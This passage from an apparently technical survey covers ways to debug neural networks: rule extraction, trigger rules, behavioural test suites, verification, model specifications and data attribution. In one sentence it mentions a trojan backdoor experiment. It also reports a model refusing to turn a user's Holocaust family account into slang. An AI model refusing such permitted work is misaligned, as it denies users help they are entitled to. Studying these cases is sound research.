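IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = b THEN class 1.

The only other combination would require i₀ to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4, so the algorithm deletes it. DeepRED repeats this for every hidden layer until the rules contain only inputs.

The same procedure can extract rules for a hidden unit if the developer cuts off the rest of the network, so that the unit becomes the output. These rules could help people understand the internal features that they currently name by reading examples.

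However, the number of rules can grow very quickly. If a rule has three conditions and each has four alternative descriptions in the layer below, substitution produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, which usually have more conditions than the original. Substituting in the next layer multiplies the number again. Each tree also only approximates the units it describes, and Zilke warns that the errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

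*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, which avoids the multiplication by translating whole premises. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE trains a tree to predict the network's output from that layer's activations. For each resulting rule, it marks which training examples satisfy the premise and trains another tree to predict these marks from the inputs. Each path that predicts "true" in this second tree becomes a rule with the original conclusion. If one premise yields four such paths and another yields six, the result is ten rules. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers and combines their predictions by voting.

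Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a black-box decision tree and with a variant of DeepRED that uses a newer tree algorithm. The table gives the average fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | Black-box tree | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (synthetic) | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) |
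| Breast cancer, histological type | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letter recognition | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED. The evidence for looking inside the network is weaker, and most of it comes from the XOR task. Each input in that task consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above one half. Neither number alone helps predict the answer, so a tree that tests one number at a time gains nothing from its first test, and the black-box tree ended up with no conditions. ECLAIRE can split on hidden-layer values, which already combine the two numbers. On the other five tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most two percentage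 points higher than the black-box tree's, and on letter recognition it was lower. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE used ten times as many rules to gain half a percentage point of fidelity.

The histological task also shows why fidelity should be compared with guessing. In this dataset, 91.3% of the samples belong to one class. The network was right 91.2% of the time, so it must have predicted that class for at least 82.5% of the samples. A rule that always predicts this class would have at least 82.5% fidelity, and might well beat all three methods.

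Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that ECLAIRE has a higher AUC here, at 77.4% compared with 72.5% for the black-box tree. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. It isn't inflated by a common class, but it measures how well the rules predict the right answer, not how closely they match the network. Reporting fidelity separately for each of the network's outputs would be more informative.

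Letter recognition is the only one of the six tasks with more than two classes. The network was 95% accurate, but ECLAIRE extracted over 1,200 rules that agreed with it on just over half of the inputs. Adding rules that a tree had learned directly from the inputs raised fidelity to 64.7%, but also raised the number of rules to over 1,800, which is too many for anyone to use to debug the network.

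### Turning attributions into trigger rules

Words are the obvious building blocks for rules about questions in English, which have no numbered inputs to compare with thresholds. Mudrakarta used the attribution scores for Neural Programmer to extract such rules, aiming to help people who write question-answering systems by hand. These systems are easy to inspect but take a lot of work to make comprehensive.

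One existing hand-written system first sorts questions by intent, such as counting entries, looking up a value or finding the row before another. Mudrakarta matched Neural Programmer's common programs to these intents by hand. For instance, *select, select, select, count* became COUNT, and *reset, reset, first, print* became FIRST. The rest of the procedure was mostly automatic:

1. Keep only questions that the network answered correctly, and ignore any operation that the network would also have chosen for an empty question.
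2. Add up each word's attribution scores over the remaining operations in the program.
3. Record the three words with the highest totals as a triple.
4. Discard every triple that occurs only once.

The surviving triples can be read as rules. "How", "many" and "times" suggest COUNT, while "before", "listed" and the marker for a word shared by the question and a table entry suggest BEFORE. The combinations matter because "listed", which often scored highest for both BEFORE and AFTER, can't distinguish them on its own.

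Some triples are less helpful. The most frequent triple for both COUNT and LOOKUP is "how", "many" and the table-match marker. This is probably reasonable, because "how many players were there" may require counting rows, whereas "how many points did Russia score" may only require reading a number from the table. But a rule that sends every "how many" question to COUNT would get the second kind wrong.

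The word "chart" is more suspicious because it appeared in triples for both FIRST and LAST, although it has nothing to do with position. Mudrakarta looked up the 20 questions that contained it and found that 15 had one of these two intents. The word is therefore a useful clue in this dataset, but a developer might not want a system to rely on it. The triples don't show whether the network relies on "chart", since they also contain "first" or "last". A developer could find out by asking the network questions that contain "chart" but neither of those words.

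Mudrakarta ranked the triples by how often they occurred, not by any of the four measures above. A triple can be frequent and still have low fidelity, as the "how many" case shows. To measure fidelity, a developer would collect all the questions that contain the three words and check how often the network chose the predicted program. This takes little effort, and the triples could then be used as rules with known error rates.

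### Growing a grammar until it matches

The triples describe only fragments of Neural Programmer's behavior, while the growing grammar that Mudrakarta proposed is meant to describe all of it. Building the grammar resembles the loop that Weiss and colleagues ran with L\*. Both methods compare a readable imitation with the network and revise the imitation, but only L\* comes with a reason to expect the process to finish.

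L\* separates two states only if it has found a continuation after which the network gives different answers, so its automaton never has more states than the smallest one that matches the network exactly. Each counterexample makes L\* add at least one state. If the smallest matching automaton has n states, L\* therefore reaches it after at most n − 1 counterexamples.

The guarantee requires n to be finite, and in practice n also has to be fairly small. Weiss and colleagues set limits on time or size because some of the networks they tried led to automata with more than 30,000 states. The guarantee also requires a reliable equivalence query. Theirs approves an automaton when it matches the cruder one, but both can be wrong about the network in the same way. In one experiment, it approved a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

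A growing grammar has no such bound. Adding a rule to handle one question can change how the grammar interprets others, so fidelity may rise or fall. Nobody knows how many rules it would take to imitate Neural Programmer on every possible question, or whether a finite number would be enough. The developer can check the grammar only against a list of sample questions. The loop can always finish on a fixed list, because the developer can write a separate rule for each question, but the resulting grammar would have perfect fidelity on the list and no coverage beyond it. The developer therefore has to decide when the match is close enough, and should do so using questions that were not used to write the rules.

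The developer could still use the search for counterexamples, which is helpful even without a guarantee. The phrases that Mudrakarta and colleagues built from trigger words would be a good place to start. A sensible grammar would ignore "in not a lot of words" at the end of a question, but Neural Programmer often changed its answer when the phrase was added. For each such disagreement, the developer could either add the network's behavior to the grammar to make it more faithful, or leave it out and record the disagreement as a fault in the network.

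### Rules about internal units

The methods described so far all end with rules that lead from inputs to outputs. Feature-guided analysis produces rules that connect a network's internal units with properties people recognise in the input. A rule might state that if unit 15 in the second layer is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34, then the picture shows a pedestrian. Developers could use such rules to find pictures with a given property or to identify situations where a network tends to fail.

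The method needs pictures labeled for the property in question. It records the units' activations for each picture and trains a decision tree to predict the label from them. Among the tree's paths with no training errors, it picks the one that applies to the most pictures.

Precision and recall replace fidelity and coverage here. Precision is the share of pictures satisfying the rule that have the property. Recall is the share of pictures with the property that satisfy the rule, so it is coverage within that group.

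Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to replicate the original study. They couldn't repeat its experiments directly, because one dataset belonged to Boeing and the original code was not public. They wrote their own version and applied it to handwritten digits and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. The average results on test data were:

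| Data | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runways (original study) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Road scenes (original study) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| Handwritten digits (replication) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma images (replication) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The much higher precision in the replication is encouraging, but its tasks were easier. The original study looked for properties that the network was not trained to output, such as shadows on the runway. The replication looked for the network's own output classes, such as the digit 3, or groups of them, such as the digits that contain a circle. A classifier's last layers have to represent its classes in order to classify inputs, so it is not surprising that rules about the units in those layers can identify the classes.

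Recall also depended heavily on the network. With different designs, it rose to an average of 82.3% for digits and 84.0% for lymphoma. When Formica and colleagues trained the better lymphoma design on five different selections of the data, recall varied by up to 22.6 percentage points, but precision varied by no more than 2.3. Such a rule is therefore quite trustworthy when it applies, but it may miss many relevant pictures, and a developer can't predict how many it will miss after retraining.

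Formica and colleagues consider the rules compact enough for engineers to interpret. This seems optimistic for the digits, because the rule for digits with a circle has 52 conditions, all about unnamed units.

### What short rule sets leave out

A rule set has to be short for people to read it, and the easiest way to shorten it is to drop the rules for rare cases, which include many failures. In the trojan experiment by Casper and colleagues, only one in 3,000 training pictures carried the green star. A rule set that ignored the star would lose about 0.03 percentage points of fidelity on the training set, too little for anyone to notice.

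ECLAIRE's fidelity is similarly insensitive. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that discarding the quarter of the intermediate rules with the lowest confidence hardly changed fidelity. They present this as an advantage, and it is one for someone who wants a compact summary. For debugging, though, high fidelity doesn't show whether the discarded rules were noise or described an unusual group of inputs that the network handles badly.

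DeepRED has a cruder version of the same problem. It could finish on the MiniBooNE data only if its trees stopped dividing any group that contained less than 3% of the examples. With about 130,000 examples, that threshold is about 3,900, so an undivided group can easily hide a fault that affects a few hundred examples.

Other methods exclude failures before extracting rules. Formica and colleagues removed every input that the network misclassified before building their trees. They note that this removed at most 4% of the digits and had little effect on the results, which is true of the averages. For lymphoma, they also kept only image patches that an existing network had classified with a score above 95%. The resulting rules describe how a network represents clear cases, but a developer looking for mistakes needs the cases that were excluded.

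Mudrakarta's triples come only from questions that Neural Programmer answered correctly. The medal question was one of these, but the program the network chose for it, *reset, prev, first, print*, is not among those that Mudrakarta matched to intents. Mudrakarta matched only programs that the network chose at least ten times on the validation questions. Questions about a largest value had their own intent, but no triple for it occurred more than once, probably because *max* was already in the default program for many tables, which left no choice to attribute. Someone who read only the extracted rules would have seen "how many" repeatedly but "most" in only one triple, for questions about the most frequent entry.

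## Stating what the network should do

A rule or grammar that faithfully imitates a network also reproduces its faults. To tell whether such a rule or grammar is wrong, a developer needs a specification that defines the correct output independently of the network.

Most networks have no specification beyond their labelled examples. These examples give the right answer only for the inputs they include, and a network that fits them by using a shortcut may fail on other inputs, such as a medal table in alphabetical order. Developers can add to the specification to cover more inputs, though no kind of addition makes it complete.

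### Labelled examples and relations between inputs

Crowdworkers supplied the questions and answers for Neural Programmer's training data. A labelled example for the medal question can show that a network names the wrong nation for one particular table, but it doesn't include the reason the correct nation is right. *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (2022) treats such reference answers as only one way to express a specification, and warns that a model with good average performance can still fail catastrophically on particular inputs.

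The developer could add examples with the rows in other orders, but a table with ten rows has 3,628,800 possible orders. A relation between inputs covers all of them. If two tables differ only in row order, the answer to the medal question must be the same for both.

The developer has to understand the task to write this relation, but doesn't need to know the answer. They shuffle the rows, run the network again and compare the answers. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Neural Programmer chose its program for the medal question without access to the medal counts, so it would take the top row of the shuffled table too. With ten nations, a random shuffle leaves the winner on top one time in ten, so one shuffle would expose the fault with 90% probability and two with 99%.

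However, a network that always answers "Norway" would pass this shuffling test, and so would one that compares silver medals. A stricter relation would catch both: if someone edits the table to give a different nation the most golds, the answer must change to that nation. But this stricter relation holds only for questions about the most golds, so someone has to work out what a question means before applying it. Even the shuffling relation has exceptions, because the answer to "who came right after Turkey" may depend on the order of the rows.

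### Behavioural test suites

A test suite combines many such requirements. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for writing test suites for networks that process language. The tester goes through a list of capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and tries to write three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers, often generated from a template.
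- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial systems that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Some of the failure rates were:

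| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" must not be negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" must not be negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Changing a place name must not change the result | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Adding "You are lame" must not make the text more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

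Each row covers many sentences of the same kind. These systems date from 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that an ordinary test set can miss a failure. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the validation examples containing a negation, yet it failed most of the tests with the negation at the end.

A suite for the medal question could fill the template "which nation earned the most … medals" with "gold", "silver" and "bronze", and pair each question with small tables in random order. A few lines of code would compute the right answers. The suite would catch the medal failure for all three kinds of medal.

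But a suite can't catch a failure that no one thought to test for. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a network that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those who received the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also received templates found 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from suggestions about what to test. The list does include robustness to irrelevant changes, but a tester would still have to realise that row order is irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues also say that a model can pass their fairness tests and still be unfair.

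### What a verifier can prove

A verifier can check every input in a region instead of a sample. An engineer first writes the desired property as a mathematical condition. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) explains that the verifier then tries to prove that the network has this property, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. A typical property is local robustness, which means that no input within a certain distance of a given one receives a different label.

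For the one-input network from the discussion of attribution, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a specification might require an output of at least 0.5 for every x between 0.5 and 0.8. For these inputs, 1 − x lies between 0.2 and 0.5. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its output lies in the same range. Subtracting that output from 1 gives a value between 0.5 and 0.8, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the interval.

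This works because the inputs form a numerical range, the requirement is an inequality, and each operation has a known effect on a range. It becomes difficult in large networks because a ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative has two cases, so n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Huang and colleagues note that verifying even simple constraints on inputs and outputs is often NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. In 2018, verifiers could handle only small networks or gave only approximate bounds.

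Better algorithms can help verify larger networks, but they can't define what a network should do. In the medal example, a developer can prove by hand that the program *reset, reset, max, print* selects the same nations in any row order, because *max* compares values. The developer also wants to prove that the network uses *max* whenever a question asks for the largest value in a column. But a verifier needs a mathematical condition for when a question asks for the largest value, and nobody has one.

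A developer could define a region around the numbers that represent "most" and prove that the network selects *max* throughout it, but the region might exclude "highest" or include "least". A list of words is easier to check. Mudrakarta suggested allowing *first* and *last* only when the question contains a synonym of those words, which would rule out the program for the medal question. But the list would presumably have to include "top", so the network could still use *first* for "which nation came top for golds". A proof that the network follows the list would be sound, but the list would not accurately express what the developer meant.

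### Written specifications for language models

Developers of language models write specifications in prose, which can express requirements that have no formula. In its Model Spec, for example, OpenAI tells models to avoid errors of fact and reasoning and to point out false premises. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, and OpenAI publishes the document partly to help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Each section has an authority level, so that a safety rule takes precedence over a style rule.

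OpenAI's Model Spec describes how models should behave, not how they should produce that behaviour. A model that named the wrong nation after someone shuffled the medal table would violate the rule against factual errors, but it's much less clear that it would violate anything if it named the right nation by reading the top row. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

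Checking whether a model follows such a document is also subject to the limits of labelled examples. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test suite of 596 prompts for 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. A language model grades each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur.

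*SpecEval* (2025) applied a more modest standard to 16 models from six developers: each model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications.

### Clauses that conflict or leave the answer open

A model can't follow a specification that contradicts itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions by finding requests on which models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without any caveats, that a move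 to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 requests, including variants that favour one of the two values.

Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests in a diverse subset of 300,000. We can learn little about any specification from this number alone, because different companies want their models to behave differently.

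The more relevant test checked five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it complied. If five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the spec may not allow any answer. All five failed on 1.1% of random requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly. When Zhang and colleagues grouped requests by how much the models disagreed, the rate rose from 0.7% in the group with the least disagreement to 9.7% in the group with the most.

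Some of these requests revealed conflicting clauses. If information could serve either legitimate research or harm, refusing can violate the principle of assuming good intentions, while providing it can violate the safety rules. Other clauses allowed different responses. When a user in danger wanted to build a weapon from household items, all the models refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others didn't, yet the judges rated all the answers compliant.

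The judges often disagreed too, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the level of agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model refused to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into modern slang. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal as acceptable pushback, while Claude 4 Sonnet's judgment was that users may transform their own text. Zhang and colleagues take such disagreements as evidence that the wording is ambiguous. But the failure rates depend on the same judges, so the disagreements also make those rates less certain.

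Disagreement between models is also an indirect sign of a faulty specification. It can come from differences in training, and models that all resolve a contradiction in the same way won't disagree. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the text of the Model Spec directly in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They kept it in ordinary language because translating it into formal logic tends to lose distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must".

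Xie and colleagues split the August 2026 version into 405 rules and grouped related rules that had the same authority level. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group for conflicts. For each conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. Without these requirements, the same model reported 221 candidates, of which only three were valid.

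In one confirmed case, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which a program will process. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began internal discussions.

At least one of the five cases is debatable. In it, a parent describes putting a child at risk and then asks for reassurance that she isn't a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. But a model that withholds the reassurance would violate neither rule, so the case doesn't meet Xie and colleagues' definition of a conflict. There may also be more than five conflicts, since the search covered only those between two rules of equal authority and may have missed some.

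### When the shortcut is useful

A developer can know exactly what a network relies on and still not know whether that reliance is a fault. Suppose developers discover that a hospital's network for detecting a lung disease uses the type of scanner. The hospital reserves its portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds. Since 60% of these patients have the disease, the scanner type is useful evidence.

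Suppose that a shadow on the scan doubles the odds of disease. For a patient on the portable scanner, the odds go from 60:40 to 120:40, a probability of 75%. Another hospital uses a portable scanner for everyone who arrives at night, and only 20% of them have the disease. There, the same shadow raises the odds from 20:80 to 40:80, a probability of 33%, but the network would still output 75%.

If the network is meant to estimate the probability of disease for patients at the original hospital under its current practice, it is correct to use the scanner type, and ignoring it would make the network worse. But if it is meant to report what the scan shows about the lungs, scanning the same patient on another machine shouldn't change its answer, just as shuffling the rows shouldn't change the answer to the medal question. Relying on the scanner is then a failure even if the network is only ever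 used at that hospital.

The doctors might well prefer a report on the lungs alone. They already know that the patient is too ill to get up, and might count this fact twice if the network's score also reflects it. The hospital's practice could also change, for instance if it bought more portable scanners. Attribution can show that the network uses the scanner type, but someone has to decide where the hospital will use the network and for what purpose.

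### Recognising a failure on sight

People can often recognise a failure without a written specification. Anyone who reads English can see that the word "at" shouldn't select a row, and that "25.net" isn't an email address. People may also agree on how serious a failure is. When Ribeiro and colleagues had a new person rate the bugs from their study, the overall results were nearly identical to those from the participants' own ratings. But this was only one person, and overall results can be similar even when people disagree about individual bugs.

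The reply doesn't work for the medal question, because the answer was correct and showed no failure. It doesn't work for the scanner either, since a doctor can't tell from a correct diagnosis whether the network would also be right in another hospital. In other cases, people see the same output and judge it differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when the principles for a language model conflict or leave gaps, annotators have considerable discretion in choosing between its answers.

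Even when people recognise a failure on sight, they are comparing the output with an unwritten idea of what it should be. This works as long as they can look at every output themselves. If a program has to check thousands of answers, or a colleague has to decide whether a repair worked, someone needs to write down at least part of that idea.

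## Tracing a failure to the training data

Once a developer decides that a behaviour is a fault, the next step is to find its cause, which may lie in the training data, the network's design, or the interaction between them. Mudrakarta tried to separate the effects of data and design for KDG, the most accurate network at the time on the table questions. A single copy of KDG answered 43.3% of them correctly, compared with 34.8% for its best predecessor, and its developers credited the gain to the design.

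KDG learns from programs, but the dataset supplies only questions, tables and answers. A search therefore lists programs that produce the right answer on the given table. Many of these are spurious, meaning they reach the answer by accident, like a top-row program for the medal question. To prune such programs, Pasupat and Liang had altered each table, asked crowdworkers for the right answers on the altered versions, and thrown out every program that got any of them wrong. This eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs on 300 questions they analysed.

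Mudrakarta noticed that KDG rarely produced spurious programs, and learned from Pasupat that all of its training programs had gone through this pruning. KDG's developers hadn't tested the effect of pruning and may not have known about it. When Mudrakarta trained KDG on the unpruned programs with all other settings unchanged, its accuracy fell to 36.3%.

Without pruning, KDG improved by only 1.5 points instead of 8.5, so most of its gain depended on clean data. Mudrakarta also trained Neural Programmer on the pruned data, found no improvement, and concluded that KDG's design was essential too. If the gain required both, there is no single right way to divide it between them, so the 1.5 points don't necessarily measure the design's full contribution.

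The result for Neural Programmer is weaker evidence than it looks. The model is trained on answers rather than programs, so pruning the programs presumably changed little in its data beyond dropping some questions. A better test would add the altered tables and their answers to its training set. Mudrakarta proposes this but reports no result.

### Wrong labels, profitable shortcuts and missing cases

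The same medal table can be faulty training data in three ways. If it is labelled with a program that selects the top row, as in KDG's unpruned data, the label is wrong. If it is labelled with only the nation's name, as in Neural Programmer's data, the label is right, but a model can also get the answer by the shortcut of selecting the top row. And if no table in the dataset lists the winner further down, no training example penalises that shortcut.

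Wrong labels are the easiest of these to search for, since there is a faulty record to find. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) presents Rain, a system that takes a user's complaint and looks for the smallest set of training records whose removal would resolve it. In one example, a company predicts which shoppers will stop using its clients' websites. It collects training data from those websites, so a new checkout step on one of them can corrupt many records at once. The retrained model then underestimates how many shoppers will leave, and a client complains that a number on a chart is too low.

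Trying every set would mean training up to 2ⁿ models for n records, so Rain estimates the effect of each removal. One version first infers which predictions were wrong, then looks for the records behind them. It does badly when many different sets of wrong predictions could explain the same total. The other version estimates each record's effect on the disputed number directly, and Wu and colleagues found it more accurate. In some settings it worked where other methods found no faulty records. Methods that didn't use the complaint did poorly when the label errors were systematic, perhaps because a model that has learned a consistent error fits the bad records well, so they no longer stand out.

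Rain assumes that incorrect labels cause the complaint. But a record whose removal resolves the complaint could be correct and merely unusual, so someone still has to check it.

Checking labels can't reveal a shortcut that works on the training examples, because the labels are right. The developer can instead write the suspected shortcut as a rule and score it on both the training examples and altered copies where the shortcut and the intended method give different answers. If "take the top row" does well on the original tables and badly on the altered ones, a model can do well in training by learning it. Pasupat and Liang's pruning did this check automatically for every program on the list. For a network that doesn't use programs, the developer has to think of the rule first.

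Scoring the existing training examples cannot reveal a case that is missing from them. The developer has to name a condition, such as a medal table whose winner is not in the top row, and count the training examples that meet it. If there are few or none, the developer can construct some and test the network on them, as with Neural Programmer and the altered tables. The test matters because a gap in the data doesn't always cause a failure. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems that required multiplication and then addition, but none in the reverse order. The model solved all 200 test problems that required addition and then multiplication.

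### What data attribution estimates

Data attribution estimates how a network's behaviour would change if given training examples were removed or reweighted. Give each of the n training examples a weight, where 1 means normal use and 0 means removal. Let f(w) be some measurement of the network that results from training with the weights w, such as its loss on one test question. Removing a set S of examples then changes the measurement by

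Δ(S) = f(1 − 1_S) − f(1),

where 1 stands for a list of ones and 1_S for a list with ones only at the examples in S.

Tracing a failure to the training examples that caused it differs from looking for examples that resemble it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) showed this difference in a language model that had learned facts from text. Retraining the model without the examples that the paper's attribution method selected reduced its accuracy on those facts more than retraining it without the examples that a benchmark listed as the facts' sources.

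Retraining gives Δ(S) directly, but every set needs its own training run. Influence functions, which come from statistics, replace the run with a formula. For the removal of a single example i, the estimate is

Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and ∇ marks a gradient with respect to the network's weights. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ is example i's pull on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the movement of the weights when that pull is removed, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying by ∇f converts this movement into a change in the measurement.

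The smallest useful example is a model with one weight, θ, which tries to match the labels 1, 1, 1 and 9. If the loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)², training gives the mean, θ = 3. To estimate what happens without the 9:

1. The gradient of its loss is θ − y = 3 − 9 = −6.
2. The second derivative of every example's loss is 1, so H = 1.
3. The measurement is θ itself, so ∇f = 1.
4. The estimated change is ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

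The formula therefore predicts that θ will fall to 1.5. Retraining on the three remaining labels gives 1.

The error arises because the formula takes the slope at one point and assumes it stays constant. If the 9 has weight w, the fitted value is (3 + 9w)/(3 + w) and its slope is 24/(3 + w)², which rises from 1.5 at full weight to 2.67 as the weight goes to zero. The plain gradient with respect to an input has the same weakness, which Integrated Gradients corrects by averaging gradients along a path.

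This particular error almost disappears with more data. For a mean of n labels, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is three quarters here and 99.998% with 50,000 labels. The error returns when the developer removes many examples at once. For k removed examples, the formula gives (n − k)/n of the true change, so if the developer removes half the data, the estimate is only half the true change.

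Deep networks add worse problems. The influence-function formula assumes that training found the one lowest point of the loss, and that retraining would find the new lowest point close by. A deep network's loss can have many low points, and a small change in the data may send training towards a different one. The Hessian is also too large to compute, with 10¹² entries for a network of a million weights, so practical methods approximate it. Park and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against reference scores fitted to the results of many training runs. The scores from influence functions had a correlation of 0.03 with the reference, no better than random numbers.

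### Scoring the estimates against retraining

The usual way to test a data attribution method is the linear datamodeling score:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output on a test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs, and average it over many test examples.

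A method that puts the subsets in exactly the right order scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The test takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the training data, and trained five networks on each one to average out the effects of chance.

Training networks on tens of thousands of random subsets and fitting the scores to the results works well, but few developers have the computing power to do it. Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, needs far fewer networks. It treats the network as if it were logistic regression, a simple classifier with a good formula for estimating the effect of removing a training example. This classifier's inputs are the network's gradients, compressed to a few thousand numbers per example. On CIFAR-10, TRAK achieved a rank correlation of 0.355 with 100 saved states of networks taken from many training runs, and 0.329 when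 all 100 came from only five runs. Park and colleagues report that it matched the subset method with less than a hundredth of the computation, but a rank correlation of about a third is still a poor guide to debugging.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predicted the effects of changing the training data much more accurately than earlier methods, partly because they fixed the initial weights and the order of the examples. Otherwise, two networks trained on identical data can differ by chance, and no score for the data can predict that difference. Fixing both let them estimate how one particular network would have turned out with different data. This suits debugging, because the developer has a particular faulty network to explain.

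They also stopped approximating the slope. MAGIC applies the chain rule backwards through every training step and adds up each example's contribution along the way. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model that they trained further to follow instructions, it scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. (The 0.25 and TRAK's 0.355 come from different tests.)

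MAGIC still extrapolates along a straight line. Applied to the labels 1, 1, 1 and 9, it would predict 1.5, just as the influence function does. Its accuracy fell in the same way when Ilyas and Engstrom removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%. Their test also removed examples at random, whereas a developer would remove the ones with the highest scores. Removing those examples pushes the network further from where MAGIC measured the slope, so the near-perfect test results may not carry over to an actual repair.

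For one test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. On CIFAR-10, that took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK took at least 20 times as long. But MAGIC needs a separate backward run for every test example, so explaining 1,000 answers individually would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, whereas TRAK would need hardly any more than it does for one.

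Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, note that one backward run can compute attribution scores for any weighted combination of test examples. They use this to estimate scores for many examples from a limited number of runs, and report better results than other methods with the same compute budget. For debugging, a simple average may be enough. A failure mode is a class of inputs, so a developer can average the loss over all the known failures and use a single run.

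Long training runs are a harder obstacle. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million weights that they trained from scratch over 30,518 steps. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores ended up too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth kept the scores finite, but they reached only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, too low to distinguish from chance.

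In a model with 152 million weights, the scores over windows of 100 steps were between 0.86 and 0.99. A developer can therefore identify which examples in a short stretch of training affected a behaviour, but can't yet trust MAGIC to search the whole training history of even a small language model. Ilyas and Engstrom's reported successes on language models also come from further training of existing models, which is much shorter than training from scratch.

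### Unwanted lessons in preference data

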